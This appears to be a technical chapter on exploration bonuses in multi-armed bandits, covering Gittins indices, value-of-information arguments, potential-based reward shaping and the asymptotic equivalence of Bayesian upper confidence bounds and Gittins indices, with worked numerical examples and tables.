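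For a given amount of prior information, the value of the retirement problem is a convex function of the estimated mean, so a wider spread of estimates with the same average is worth at least as much. The less familiar arm also remains the less familiar one after a pull. Backward induction from the last pull therefore shows that the less familiar arm is worth at least as much, whatever the lump sum. It then takes at least as large a lump sum to make the chooser retire, so the arm's index is at least as high.

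The learning component comes from uncertainty about the arm's mean. A coin known to be fair has a learning component of zero, although its next toss is just as unpredictable as the first reward from the uniform arm. The theorem compares only beliefs from the same family with the same expected reward, so it does not justify ranking two arbitrary beliefs by their variances.

### Noise never raises the bonus

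Noisy rewards make an arm harder to learn about. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* (Yao, 2006) proves that raising the noise variance of a normal arm never raises its index. The expected reward does not depend on the noise, so the bonus cannot rise either.

The proof compares two choosers who have the same belief about the mean but see rewards with different noise variances, say 1 and 4. The chooser with the cleaner data can add artificial noise of variance 3 to each reward and decide when to stop as if the altered rewards were real. Their decisions then follow the same pattern as the other chooser's. Their expected rewards are also the same, because the artificial noise averages zero and they decide on each pull before its noise is added. The chooser with the cleaner data can therefore do at least as well as the other, and perhaps better by using the true rewards.

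Measuring rewards in units half as large doubles the index, the bonus, and the standard deviations of the belief and the noise. If the belief is twice as wide but the noise stays the same, the problem is the rescaled one with less noise, so the bonus at least doubles. In general, the bonus of a normal arm grows at least in proportion to the standard deviation of the belief, which gives a short proof of Gittins and Wang's result for this case.

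Yao reproduces index values that Gittins tabulated, and rescaling them shows how much noise affects the index. The arm below has belief N(0, 1), so its expected reward is 0 and its index equals its bonus. The row without noise follows directly from the retirement problem, because a single noiseless pull reveals the arm's true mean.

| Noise variance | Bonus at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Bonus at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
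|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The row for a noise variance of 100 covers a case from the previous section, where the alternative was an arm with a known reward of 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the index is 0.16, so the chooser should pull the known arm. A bonus based on perfect information was 1.8 there, which would have led them to pull the noisy arm. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the index is 0.55, so the noisy arm is now worth trying, although the value of one observation is still almost zero by the knowledge gradient. The Gittins index gets both cases right because it accounts for how slowly the chooser learns about the arm and how long they have to use what they learn.

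### The value of information in the actual bandit

The $V$ in the Gittins identity is the value of a retirement problem, which differs from the problem of choosing among several arms. If the 0.3 arm is the only arm, there is nothing to switch to, so information has no value and the exact bonus is zero. With two independent copies of the arm and no others, each has an exact bonus of 0.189. When the 0.3 arm is paired with a known arm paying 0.6, its exact bonus is 0.378. The Gittins bonus is 0.511 in all three cases.

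When the only alternative is a known arm, the Gittins bonus is the largest exact bonus that the uncertain arm can have. To see why, let the known arm be worth $M$ and the uncertain arm be in state $s$. If $M$ is below $M^*$, pulling is optimal, and substituting its value for $V(s;M)$ turns the exact bonus into

$$\gamma\big((1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(S';M)] - r(s)\big),$$

which never falls as $M$ rises. If $M$ is above $M^*$, the exact bonus is $\gamma(\mathbb{E}[V(S';M)] - M)$, which never rises with $M$. The peak is at $M^*$, where the exact bonus equals the Gittins bonus. Kaelbling's description of the index, as expected payoff plus the value of the information from choosing the arm, is therefore exactly right when the alternative pays $\nu$. Beside any other known arm the index may overstate that value, but it cannot understate it.

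Weber's paper also shows that the more arms the chooser already has, the less another one adds to the optimal value. The 0.3 arm is worth 3 on its own but adds only 0.78 when the chooser already has the arm that pays 0.6. An arm's Gittins index doesn't depend on the other arms, so the chooser can compute it for each arm separately.

Gaps between indices do not measure how much value is lost by choosing the wrong arm, either. The 0.3 arm's index exceeds the known arm's by 0.211, but a chooser who pulls the known arm once and then returns to the optimal plan loses 0.078, the difference between the exact scores of 0.678 and 0.6. Each index uses its own lump sum, so the bonuses of two arms are changes in the values of two different problems. The theorem guarantees that the highest index belongs to an optimal arm, so Edwards and colleagues call the bonus a measure of the value of exploring. This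 is a looser claim than saying it equals the value of information in the bandit at hand.

### Computing the index

The index theorem replaces the Bellman equation for the whole bandit with a separate, much smaller problem for each arm. After a pull, only the pulled arm needs a new index.

Chakravorty and Mahajan compare methods for computing the Gittins indices of an arm with a finite number $m$ of states. One method starts with the state that has the highest reward, whose index equals that reward, and finds the other indices in descending order. It takes about $m^4/3$ arithmetic operations. Eliminating each state from the calculation once its index is known reduces this to about $2m^3/3$. Scully and Terenin report that the running time of the fastest current algorithm grows more slowly than $m^3$.

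Beliefs can take infinitely many values, so Edwards goes back to the retirement problem. The procedure starts with an interval that must contain the index and tests the payment in the middle. For this payment, the computer works backwards from a point many pulls ahead, assuming learning stops there. If pulling is better than taking the payment, the index is in the upper half of the interval; otherwise, it is in the lower half. Each test halves the interval.

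The two simplifications in the previous section give the starting interval. The index that allows for only one more observation, KGI, is a lower bound on the true index, and the index that assumes one pull reveals everything is an upper bound. For the uniform arm at $\gamma = 0.9$, these bounds are 0.636 and 0.760, and the true index is 0.703. Halving the interval eleven times locates the index to within 0.0001.

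Edwards computed the indices of 5,151 yes/no states to this accuracy in just over four minutes on one processor, looking 200 pulls ahead for each. Normal arms take more computation because their rewards are continuous, but changing the expected reward of such an arm shifts its index by the same amount, so one set of calculations covers every mean. Small errors do little harm because they affect the choice only between arms with nearly equal indices, where a wrong choice loses little reward. Scully and Terenin still regard efficient computation for general arms with continuous states as a significant open problem.

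## Recovering a value function from any bonus

The derivation of the Gittins bonus starts with a decision problem and ends with a score. Cserna and colleagues instead start with any index rule and construct a function of the arm's state whose expected change after a pull equals the rule's bonus. A chooser who looks one step ahead with this function makes the same choices as the index rule. Because the construction works for any bonus, it doesn't show that every exploration bonus is a change in the value of the chooser's knowledge.

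### Solving backwards for one arm

Fix the time $t$ and consider a single arm. Write $s$ for its state, which for a yes/no arm is the pair $(\alpha,\beta)$, and $S'$ for its state after one more pull. Let $B_t(s)$ be the bonus that the index rule gives the arm at time $t$. The function $v_i$ for arm $i$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[v_i(S')] - v_i(s) = B_t(s).$$

Cserna and colleagues solve this from the end:

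1. Take the largest number of pulls the arm could have had by time $t$, and set $v_i$ to 0 in every state with that many pulls.
2. Move to the states with one pull fewer. In each of them, $v_i$ is the average of the values after a success and after a failure, minus the bonus:
$$v_i(\alpha,\beta) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,v_i(\alpha+1,\beta) + \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,v_i(\alpha,\beta+1) - B_t(\alpha,\beta).$$
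3. Repeat until every state with at least one pull has a value.

The procedure can always continue because each pull increases the arm's pull count, so the arm never returns to an earlier state and each equation has a single unknown.

Their version of UCB adds $\sqrt{c \ln t / n}$ to the posterior mean of an arm with $n$ pulls (UCB1's bonus has $c = 2$). With $c = 1$ and $t = 100$, the bonus is 2.15 after one pull, 1.52 after two, 1.24 after three and 1.07 after four. $v_i$ rises by these amounts at the second, third, fourth and fifth pulls. The next bonus is the same after a success as after a failure, so $v_i$ depends only on the number of pulls. If $v_i$ is 0 after 100 pulls, it is −39.7 after one. The recursion can't be extended back to zero pulls, because the bonus of an arm with no pulls is infinite.

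### Why one step of lookahead reproduces the rule

The function for the whole belief state is the sum over arms, $v(b) = \sum_i v_i(s_i)$. One-step lookahead gives arm $a$ the value

$$q_a = \bar\mu_a(b) + \mathbb{E}[v(b') \mid b, a]$$

and pulls the arm with the highest value. Cserna and colleagues prove that this is always the arm the index rule would pull, provided both break ties in the same way.

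To see why, subtract $v(b)$, the value of the null action, from every $q_a$, which leaves the ranking unchanged. What remains is

$$q_a - v(b) = \bar\mu_a(b) + \sum_i \Big(\mathbb{E}[v_i(S_i') \mid a] - v_i(s_i)\Big).$$

Pulling arm $a$ doesn't change the states of the other arms, so every term in the sum is zero except the one for $a$. That term is $B_t(s_a)$ by construction. The right-hand side is therefore the expected reward of arm $a$ plus its bonus, which is its score under the index rule.

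The theorem is only about choices, so the function need not be a true value. A sum over arms could hardly equal the value of a bandit anyway, since the 0.3 arm and the known arm that gives 0.6 are worth 3 and 6 separately but only 6.78 together. Cserna and colleagues point out that the function they recover from the Gittins index leads to optimal choices but is not the optimal value function.

### The shape depends on an arbitrary starting point

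Cserna and colleagues plotted the functions for UCB and the Gittins index. The UCB function rises with the number of pulls, ever more slowly, and does not depend on the success rate. Among states with the same number of pulls, the Gittins function is lowest for middling success rates and rises towards both low and high ones, more strongly at $t = 200$ than at $t = 10$. They had expected it to rise steadily with the success rate. They attribute the difference to the value of learning that an arm is bad, which saves further exploration.

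But the equation for $v_i$ has many solutions. The posterior mean does not change on average when the chooser pulls the arm, so adding any multiple of it to $v_i$ leaves every bonus the same. The same is true of the posterior probability that the arm's success rate exceeds one half, and of the posterior expectation of any other function of the rate. The values in step 1 determine the solution, and they need not be zero.

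The next table uses Gittins bonuses at $\gamma = 0.9$ for an arm with a uniform prior. The recursion starts from the states with three pulls, where $v_i$ is zero in one case and equals the posterior mean in the other.

| First two results | Posterior mean | Gittins bonus | $v_i$, starting from zero | $v_i$, starting from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 0.75 | 0.095 | −0.095 | 0.655 |
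| One of each | 0.50 | 0.135 | −0.135 | 0.365 |
| Two failures | 0.25 | 0.130 | −0.130 | 0.120 |

Starting from zero gives the shape Cserna and colleagues found, which is lowest in the middle, while starting from the mean gives a function that rises with the success rate. Both lead to the same choices, so the dip can't be evidence about what an arm is worth.

The size of the bonuses also explains the dip more simply. When the recursion starts from zero, $v_i(s)$ is minus the expected total bonus on the arm if the chooser kept pulling it to the end. Gittins bonuses tend to be largest for middling success rates, where the chooser has most to learn, so the function is lowest there.

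### Simulations and a regret bound

On an ordinary bandit, the method cannot beat the index rule it starts from, but the value function also makes it possible to look further ahead. Cserna and colleagues simulated 5,200 problems with three yes/no arms, drawing the success rates from the uniform distribution. They used value functions derived from the Gittins index at $\gamma = 0.99$ and from UCB with $c = 0.4$. To their surprise, looking three steps ahead instead of one did not reduce Bayesian regret. They saw virtually no improvement with up to ten steps, at which point the search became too slow. They suggest that a deeper and more selective search might do better.

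The construction gives a reason to doubt that. Over several pulls, the expected changes in $v$ add up to the bonuses of the arms pulled. A three-step lookahead therefore finds the plan with the highest expected total of rewards and bonuses over three pulls. Planning further ahead this way does not correct a bonus that is too large or too small.

The second experiment used 5,300 problems in which the arms were discounts of 20%, 10% and 0%. A larger discount never makes a purchase less likely, so the order of the success rates is known. A sale at a smaller discount brings in more money. The algorithm drew sets of success rates from the arms' separate posteriors, threw away any set in the wrong order, and averaged the rest. It then used these averages as the success probabilities in a one-step lookahead, with the same $v$ as before.

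With the Gittins-derived function, this method beat every other method in the comparison, including the plain Gittins index and a version of Thompson sampling that also knew the order. With the UCB-derived function, it did slightly worse than with the Gittins-derived one, but far better than plain UCB. The win over the informed version of Thompson sampling is more meaningful than the win over the plain Gittins index, because the plain index had less information.

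However, the theorem does not apply to this problem, and the choice of starting values now affects the arms' scores. The posterior mean of a single arm stays the same on average only if the chooser predicts the next result from that arm's own posterior. Before any data, the known order raises the expected success rate of the 20% arm from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowers that of the 0% arm to 0.25. Adding six times the posterior mean to each $v_i$ would then raise the first arm's score by 0.5 and lower the last arm's by 0.5. The good results therefore depend on using one particular solution of the equation, which the bonuses alone do not determine.

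Cserna and colleagues also prove that with the UCB-derived function and $c > 1$, regret over $T$ pulls grows no faster than $\sqrt{T \ln T}$. They note that this bound is no tighter than existing ones for UCB. The simulations used $c = 0.4$, which the proof does not cover.

The proof compares scores with true means. Let $z_a$ be the score of the arm that the rule pulls and $z_*$ the score of the best arm. Since the rule pulls the arm with the highest score, $z_a \ge z_*$, and the regret from one pull satisfies

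$$\mu^* - \mu_a \;\le\; (z_a - \mu_a) - (z_* - \mu^*).$$

The best arm's score seldom falls below its true mean, so the second bracket adds little to the total regret. The first bracket is rarely more than twice the bonus, and the bonuses of the pulled arms sum to order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. The argument depends only on the score being an upper confidence bound, so it would work equally well without $v$.

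### Three tests for a bonus

The recursion works for any bonus, including absurd ones. Suppose a rule gives a bonus of 1 to arms with an odd number of pulls and 0 to arms with an even number. The corresponding $v_i$ rises by 1 at every second pull, and one-step lookahead with it reproduces the rule exactly. A rule that penalizes unfamiliar arms also has such a function, which falls as the chooser learns. Finding a $v$ for a given bonus is therefore no evidence that the bonus measures the value of information.

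In reinforcement learning, the potential-based bonuses discussed below are changes in a function of the state, but designers often find it easier to say which actions they want to encourage. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues show how to turn any extra reward into such a change, at least on average. Their agent learns a second value function for the negative of the extra reward, and the changes in that function reproduce the reward. This is the recursion of Cserna and colleagues with a discount factor. The parallel also shows that every $v_i$ is a value function of a sort, since it gives the prospects of someone who must keep pulling the arm and pay the bonus as a fee each time. However, information is useless to that person because they have no choices to make.

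For the value-of-information reading to have content, a bonus should pass three tests.

1. **The function $v$ is the value function of a real decision problem.** It should give the highest expected total of the arm's own rewards for someone who has something else to switch to. Such a function is convex in beliefs, so the bonus can never be negative, which rules out the penalty for unfamiliar arms. The retirement problem supplies a suitable $v$ for the Gittins index. The knowledge gradient also passes, since its bonus is exact for a chooser who will see only one more reward.
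2. **The same decision problem holds as time passes.** After a pull, the chooser should face the situation that the previous bonus assumed would follow. The knowledge gradient fails this test, because it treats the next observation as the last one and then does the same again in the following period. That is why it never tries the uniform arm beside one that pays 0.7, even at $\gamma = 0.99$. The Gittins index passes. For any fixed lump sum $M$, comparing the index with $(1-\gamma)M$ gives the optimal choice now and after every later result. The lump sum used to calculate the bonus moves with the results, but the discount factor and the available choices do not.
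3. **The bonus vanishes when no observation could change a choice.** The odd-and-even rule fails, since it would give a bonus of 1 to a coin that the chooser knows to be fair.

In an ordinary bandit, passing the first test implies passing the third. If one plan is best now and would still be best after any result, its expected value does not change on average, so neither does $v$. The third test is still useful because one can apply it to a formula without knowing $v$. Also, the Gittins bonus of an arm that moves between known states, where the change in value comes from the arm itself, passes the first test but fails the third.

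### Separating information from opportunity

Outside bandits, that kind of change is normal, because an action can move an agent to a better place as well as teach it something. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, separate the two effects. Their state has a physical part $x$ and a history $h$ of everything the agent has observed, and $h_0$ is the history at the start. They split the optimal value into

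$$V(x,h) = \underbrace{V(x,h) - V(x,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V(x,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

The value of opportunity is what the physical position would be worth to someone with only the initial beliefs. The value of information is whatever the agent's experience adds to that.

Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat 21 units of food at every step. A nearby bush yields 150 units at every step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Each move between the plants subtracts 5 units, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.95$. Staying on the weed forever is worth 420. Going to the bush, tasting it, and returning if it is empty is worth 600. A caterpillar that ignores what it could learn compares only fixed policies, and it values moving to the bush permanently at 280, so it never leaves the weed.

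Being at the bush before tasting it is worth 637, which is the value of opportunity there. If the bush turns out to be rich, the caterpillar's prospects rise to 3,000, and if it is empty, they fall to 394. The value of information in Lidayan and colleagues' sense is 2,363 if the bush is rich and −243 if it is empty. It can be negative because it includes the effect of bad news. Its average over the two results is about +18, and this average can never be negative, by the convexity argument given earlier.

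A standard bandit has no physical part, so the value of opportunity is constant. Any change in $V$ is therefore a change in their value of information, and the exact bonus is $\gamma$ times the expected change in $V$.

### Bonuses that leave the best plan unchanged

Lidayan and colleagues go on to study bonuses that an agent receives as extra reward while it learns. They concentrate on bonuses of the form

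$$F = \gamma\,\varphi(b') - \varphi(b),$$

where $b$ is the belief state before the action, $b'$ is the one after it, and $\varphi$ is any bounded function, called the potential. This is the shaping bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, with belief states in place of physical ones. Lidayan and colleagues prove that it still leaves the best plan unchanged.

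Suppose a fully planning agent compares complete plans by their expected discounted totals. Along any sequence of belief states $b_0, b_1, b_2, \dots$, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\varphi(b_{k+1}) - \varphi(b_k)\big) = -\varphi(b_0).$$

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The total of every plan therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best plan remains the best whatever $\varphi$ is. Lidayan and colleagues also prove a converse, that any bonus without this form changes the optimal behaviour in some problem. Such a bonus may still do no harm in many others.

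An agent that looks only one step ahead ignores the later terms that would cancel the first change in potential. It chooses the arm with the largest $\bar\mu_a(b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(b')\mid b,a] - \varphi(b)$, so the potential affects its choice, and helps if $\varphi$ resembles the optimal value. In the earlier example of the 0.3 arm beside a known arm that pays 0.6, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a one-step agent with no bonus compares 0.3 with 0.6 and never explores. With $\varphi = V$, the uncertain arm scores 0.3 + 6.48 − 6.78 = 0 and the known arm scores 0.6 + 6.10 − 6.78 = −0.08, so the agent correctly explores.

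Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value as a potential, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that this is circular, because finding that value is the task. A potential that is easier to compute can still help. With $V^{\text{stop}}$, the value if learning stops now, as the potential, the one-step agent follows the knowledge gradient.

For this one-step comparison, the potential-based bonus and the exact bonus are interchangeable. With $\varphi = V$ they differ by $(1-\gamma)V(b)$, which is the same for every arm. But they have different effects on an agent that plans ahead and receives the bonus as real reward. Suppose the known arm pays 0.85, slightly more than the uncertain arm's index of 0.81. The values are then:

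| Plan | True value | With the exact bonus added as reward | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the known arm forever | 8.50 | 8.50 | 0 |
| Try the uncertain arm first | 8.36 | 8.76 | −0.14 |

The exact bonus of 0.405 makes the planner explore when it should not. The planner's calculation already includes the benefit of learning, so adding the bonus counts that benefit twice. The potential-based bonus avoids this by subtracting the value of the state the agent leaves. An exact value of information is the right amount to add to a one-step score, but not to the rewards of an agent whose planning already accounts for what it will learn.

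How much a potential can mislead an agent depends on how far ahead it plans. Lidayan and colleagues show that an agent which maximizes the shaped total over $k$ steps loses at most

$$2\gamma^k\Big(\varphi_{\max} + R_{\max}\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

compared with the optimum, where $\varphi_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the largest possible sizes of the potential and the reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a potential of at most 10, the bound is 0.2 for a lookahead of 50 steps. For ten steps it is 13, more than the agent could earn in total, so it guarantees nothing.

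When a problem ends after a fixed number of pulls, nothing cancels the last potential, and designers usually set it to zero. Potentials can also change with time. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the terms still cancel if each state's potential is evaluated at the time the agent visits that state. The functions of Cserna and colleagues do not meet this condition, which is the second test in another form. Cserna and colleagues calculate a new $v$ for every time step and use the same one before and after the pull, so successive terms need not cancel.

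### A potential with a definite meaning

In *Knowledge is reward*, Ambrogioni (2021) defines the potential directly instead of solving for it. It is the expected reward if the agent draws one possible world at random from its beliefs and then acts forever as if that world were real, learning nothing more. When the agent chooses between the uncertain 0.3 arm and the known arm that yields 0.6, it settles on the uncertain arm with probability 0.3, so the potential is 10 × (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 5.1. The optimal value of 6.78 lies between this and 7.2, the value if the agent knew everything from the start. Ambrogioni calls the gap between the potential and the optimal value the value of future information, and trains the agent to learn it.

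Even when a potential has a clear meaning, its changes may not measure the value of an observation. With two pulls left and a choice between the uniform arm and one that pays 0.7, one result from the uniform arm cannot change the best final pull, so observing it has no value. Yet Ambrogioni's potential for that final pull would rise from 0.640 to 0.675 on average, because the random draw picks the worse arm less often as beliefs sharpen. A bonus based on this potential alone would fail the third test. Ambrogioni's agent can correct for the discrepancy because it chooses arms by the sum of the potential and the learned remainder.

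### A bandit experiment

Lidayan and colleagues tested potential-based bonuses on a two-armed bandit whose arms had success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, in random order. Each problem lasted ten pulls. A neural network chose the arms, and an outer learning algorithm adjusted the network over many problems to find a good strategy. Only the outer algorithm received the bonus. The potential was the number of times the network had pulled whichever arm first gave a reward, and it was reset to zero after the tenth pull.

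With no bonus, the networks explored too much at first and improved gradually. The potential-based bonus reduced regret sooner, and the networks still reached the optimal strategy. Networks that instead received the pull count itself as a reward never reached that strategy. In some problems, the worse arm happens to succeed first. Each further pull of it then raises the count by 1, while switching to the better arm adds only 0.8 to the expected reward, so the networks learned to keep pulling the worse arm.

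The potential in this experiment encouraged exploitation because the untrained networks were exploring too much. The result supports the cancellation argument but provides little evidence about whether bonuses measure information, since a count of pulls is not the value of a belief state.

In another experiment, the agent chose among 100 levers, one of which paid 10 and the rest nothing. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far, and $\gamma$ was 0.9. Trying a new lever raises the bonus by 0.9 compared with repeating an old one, even after the agent has found the lever that pays. Someone who knew that only one lever paid would have nothing left to learn by then, so the bonus fails the third test. It still led the agent to try more levers early on, and the agent settled on the right one. A bonus for varied choices, which was not potential-based, kept drawing the agent away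 from the winning lever.

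## When a confidence bound agrees with the Gittins index

The bonus in a confidence bound is the distance from an arm's expected reward to the top of an interval, and it can be calculated without solving a retirement problem or any other decision problem. Yet for a normal arm and a very patient chooser, that distance approaches the Gittins bonus. The two agree closely only when the remaining time is long compared with the number of times the chooser has already pulled the arm.

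### Scoring an arm by a quantile of the belief

A Bayesian upper confidence bound is a quantile of the posterior for an arm's mean. The mean lies below the $p$-quantile with probability $p$. If the posterior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the $p$-quantile is $m + \Phi^{-1}(p)\,s$, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the $p$-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The bonus is the second term, which is $2.33\,s$ at $p = 0.99$.

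Kaufmann, Cappe and Garivier (2012), in *On Bayesian Upper Confidence Bounds for Bandit Problems*, built a family of index rules from such quantiles. In the version of their Bayes-UCB rule that Kaufmann later analysed, an arm's score at time $t$ is the quantile of its posterior at level

$$1 - \frac{1}{t\,(\ln t)^c},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Take $c = 0$ and the two yes/no arms from earlier, with beliefs Beta(2,3) and Beta(10,10) at $t = 21$. The level is 0.952, the scores are 0.76 and 0.68, and the bonuses are 0.36 and 0.18. UCB1's bonuses for the same arms were 1.42 and 0.58. Bayes-UCB's scores cannot exceed 1, but they do rise while an arm goes unpulled, because the level rises with $t$. After 189 pulls of other arms, the newer arm's score has gone from 0.76 to 0.89. Its Gittins index would not have moved.

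### Russo's theorem

Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, considers an arm with normal rewards of known noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a normal belief about its mean. If $\nu_\gamma$ is the arm's Gittins index, then

$$\nu_\gamma = m + \Phi^{-1}(\gamma)\,s + o(1) \quad\text{as } \gamma \to 1,$$

where $o(1)$ stands for an error that shrinks to zero. The discount factor itself serves as the confidence level. The noise variance does not appear in the limit, although it affects the index at any particular $\gamma$.

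A rough calculation suggests why. A chooser with discount factor $\gamma$ has an effective horizon of $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ periods, the sum of the discount weights. A discovery that raises the reward in every later period is worth about $H$ times its gain per period, so it can justify a pull even if its probability is only about $1/H = 1-\gamma$. The mean exceeds its $\gamma$-quantile with probability exactly $1-\gamma$.

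Russo's proof makes this precise by bounding the index above and below. Shifting and rescaling the rewards turns any normal arm into one with belief $N(0,1)$, so the proof only needs to cover that case. After rescaling, $\sigma^2$ is measured relative to the variance of the belief. As in Weber's casino, the index is the highest charge $\lambda$ per pull at which the player can break even.

**An upper bound.** Suppose that one pull reveals the arm's true mean $\mu$. The player loses $\lambda$ on average on the first pull, then stays only if $\mu$ exceeds the charge. The break-even charge solves

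$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu - \lambda, 0)\big].$$

A player who sees only noisy rewards can do no better, so their break-even charge, the index, is at most this $\lambda$. For large $\lambda$ the expectation is close to $e^{-\lambda^2/2}/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda^2)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\tfrac12\lambda^2 + 3\ln\lambda \approx \ln H - 0.92.$$

The normal quantile $z = \Phi^{-1}(\gamma)$ satisfies a nearly identical equation, $\tfrac12 z^2 + \ln z \approx \ln H - 0.92$. As $H$ grows, the squares dominate the logarithms, and both solutions approach $\sqrt{2\ln H}$.

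**A lower bound.** Now suppose the player sees noisy rewards and follows a simple plan: pull the arm $L$ times whatever happens, then keep it for good if the estimate $m_L$ exceeds the charge and otherwise leave. The plan is worth at least

$$-L\lambda + \frac{\gamma^L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(m_L - \lambda, 0)\big].$$

Any charge at which this is positive is below the index, since the best plan does at least as well. The trial needs enough pulls to reveal the mean almost exactly, but their number must be small compared with $H$. Russo takes $L = \sigma^2(\ln H)^2$, rounded up, which meets both requirements as $H$ grows. The lower bound then also approaches $\sqrt{2\ln H}$. Noisier rewards require a longer trial, but for a sufficiently patient player its length is negligible compared with $H$, so $\sigma^2$ drops out of the limit.

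### How slowly the two converge

The proof guarantees agreement only in the limit, and the logarithms it discards become negligible slowly. The next table is for an arm with belief N(0,1), and its third column gives the index for noiseless rewards. Noise can only lower the index, so the true gap is at least as large as the one shown.

| Discount factor | $\gamma$-quantile | Gittins index without noise | Gap |
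|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.72 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 2.44 | 0.65 |
| $1 - 10^{-6}$ | 4.75 | 4.12 | 0.63 |
| $1 - 10^{-12}$ | 7.03 | 6.49 | 0.55 |

The gap behaves roughly like $2\ln z/z$. It eventually goes to zero, but it grows at first and is still above half a standard deviation when the effective horizon is a trillion periods. The relative difference shrinks more steadily, from 30% of the quantile at $\gamma = 0.9$ to 8% in the last row.

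The lower bound is looser still. With $H$ equal to a million and $\sigma^2 = 1$, Russo's choice of $L$ is 191 pulls, and that plan breaks even at a charge of 2.89. A trial of 20 pulls breaks even at 3.37, which gives a tighter lower bound. The index of this arm therefore lies between 3.37 and 4.12, so the quantile of 4.75 is too high. At ordinary discount factors, the theorem explains why the bonus is a moderate multiple of the standard deviation when data is scarce, but it does not give the bonus accurately.

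Chang and Lai had already found the asymptotic link in *Optimal Stopping and Dynamic Allocation* (1987). They replaced the separate rewards with a Wiener process, a continuous random path, and derived expansions for when the chooser should stop. These gave simple index rules that are asymptotically optimal for discounted bandits, and the results cover exponential-family rewards as well as normal ones. Russo describes the analysis as too complex for most bandit researchers and counts one citation of it in 2018, compared with more than 200 for Lai and Robbins's paper. Russo's contribution is to state and prove the link in a few pages.

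### After many pulls

Russo's theorem applies when the belief is fixed and $\gamma$ approaches 1. The agreement between the confidence bound and the Gittins index fails in an actual bandit, where $\gamma$ is fixed and the belief narrows with every pull.

The continuous-time theory gives a formula for this case. With $x = s^2/(\sigma^2\ln(1/\gamma))$, the bonus is approximately $s\,\Psi(x)$ for some function $\Psi$. As Yao reports, Chang and Lai's expansion for large $x$ is

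$$\Psi(x) \approx \sqrt{2\ln x - \ln\ln x - \ln 16\pi},$$

and for small $x$ an earlier result by Bather gives $\Psi(x) \approx \sqrt{x/2}$. Brezzi and Lai joined these ends in 2002 with three fitted pieces, using the first expression above $x = 15$ and the second below $x = 0.2$.

Take $\gamma = 0.99$, unit noise, and an arm that the chooser has pulled 1,000 times starting from a very vague belief. The belief has variance $s^2 = 0.001$ and standard deviation 0.0316, and $\ln(1/\gamma) = 0.01005$, so $x = 0.0995$ and $\Psi(x) = 0.223$. The bonus is

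$$0.0316 \times 0.223 = 0.0071.$$

The 0.99-quantile lies $2.326 \times 0.0316 = 0.074$ above the mean, which is more than ten times the formula's bonus. Gittins's numerical calculation, which Yao reproduces, gives a bonus of 0.0063, so the formula is about 11% too high. Part of the excess arises because a chooser can stop only after a whole pull, whereas in the continuous theory they can stop at any moment. Yao's correction for this lowers the estimate to 0.0065.

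The formula is less reliable for arms with moderate amounts of data. Chick and Gans, in *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems*, solved the continuous problem numerically, found the fitted pieces inaccurate in the middle range, and proposed a replacement. Both versions appear below for $\gamma = 0.99$ and unit noise:

| Pulls so far | Computed Gittins bonus | Brezzi–Lai formula | Replacement formula | Width of the 0.99-quantile |
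|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.185 | 0.415 | 0.736 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.233 |
| 500 | 0.0124 | 0.0141 | 0.0136 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.074 |

None of these errors affects the comparison with the last column. From 500 to 1,000 pulls, the Gittins bonus halves, while the quantile width falls by only 29%. For large $n$, the bonus shrinks like $1/n$ and the quantile width like $1/\sqrt n$.

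The reason lies in how much of the uncertainty the chooser can still resolve. After $n$ unit-noise pulls, another $H$ pulls will move the estimate by an amount whose standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac1n - \frac1{n+H}}.$$

If $n$ is much smaller than $H$, this is almost $1/\sqrt n$, the full standard deviation of the belief. If $n$ is much larger than $H$, it is about $\sqrt H/n$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $H = 100$, the belief has a standard deviation of 0.032, but 100 more pulls will typically move the estimate by less than 0.01. The quantile depends on all the remaining uncertainty about the arm, whereas the Gittins bonus reflects only the part that the chooser can resolve early enough to affect later choices.

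Using the wider bonus can reduce reward. Suppose the arm with 1,000 pulls has an average of 0 and another arm is known to give 0.05 per pull. A chooser following the Gittins index pulls the known arm. A chooser using the 0.99-quantile scores the uncertain arm at 0.074 and pulls that one instead. If its average stays at 0, its score does not drop below 0.05 until it has had 2,165 pulls. The chooser would give up 0.05 on each of 1,165 further pulls, although nearly all the discounted reward comes from the first few hundred.

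Russo also warns, in general terms, that confidence bounds can lead to "wasteful exploration" when observation noise is large relative to the time horizon. Noise and past data are interchangeable here because an arm with belief N(0,1) and noise variance $n$ is a rescaled version of an arm with unit noise and $n$ pulls. In the earlier table of noisy arms, the Gittins bonus at $\gamma = 0.99$ falls from 1.72 to 0.20, while the quantile bonus would be 2.33 in every row.

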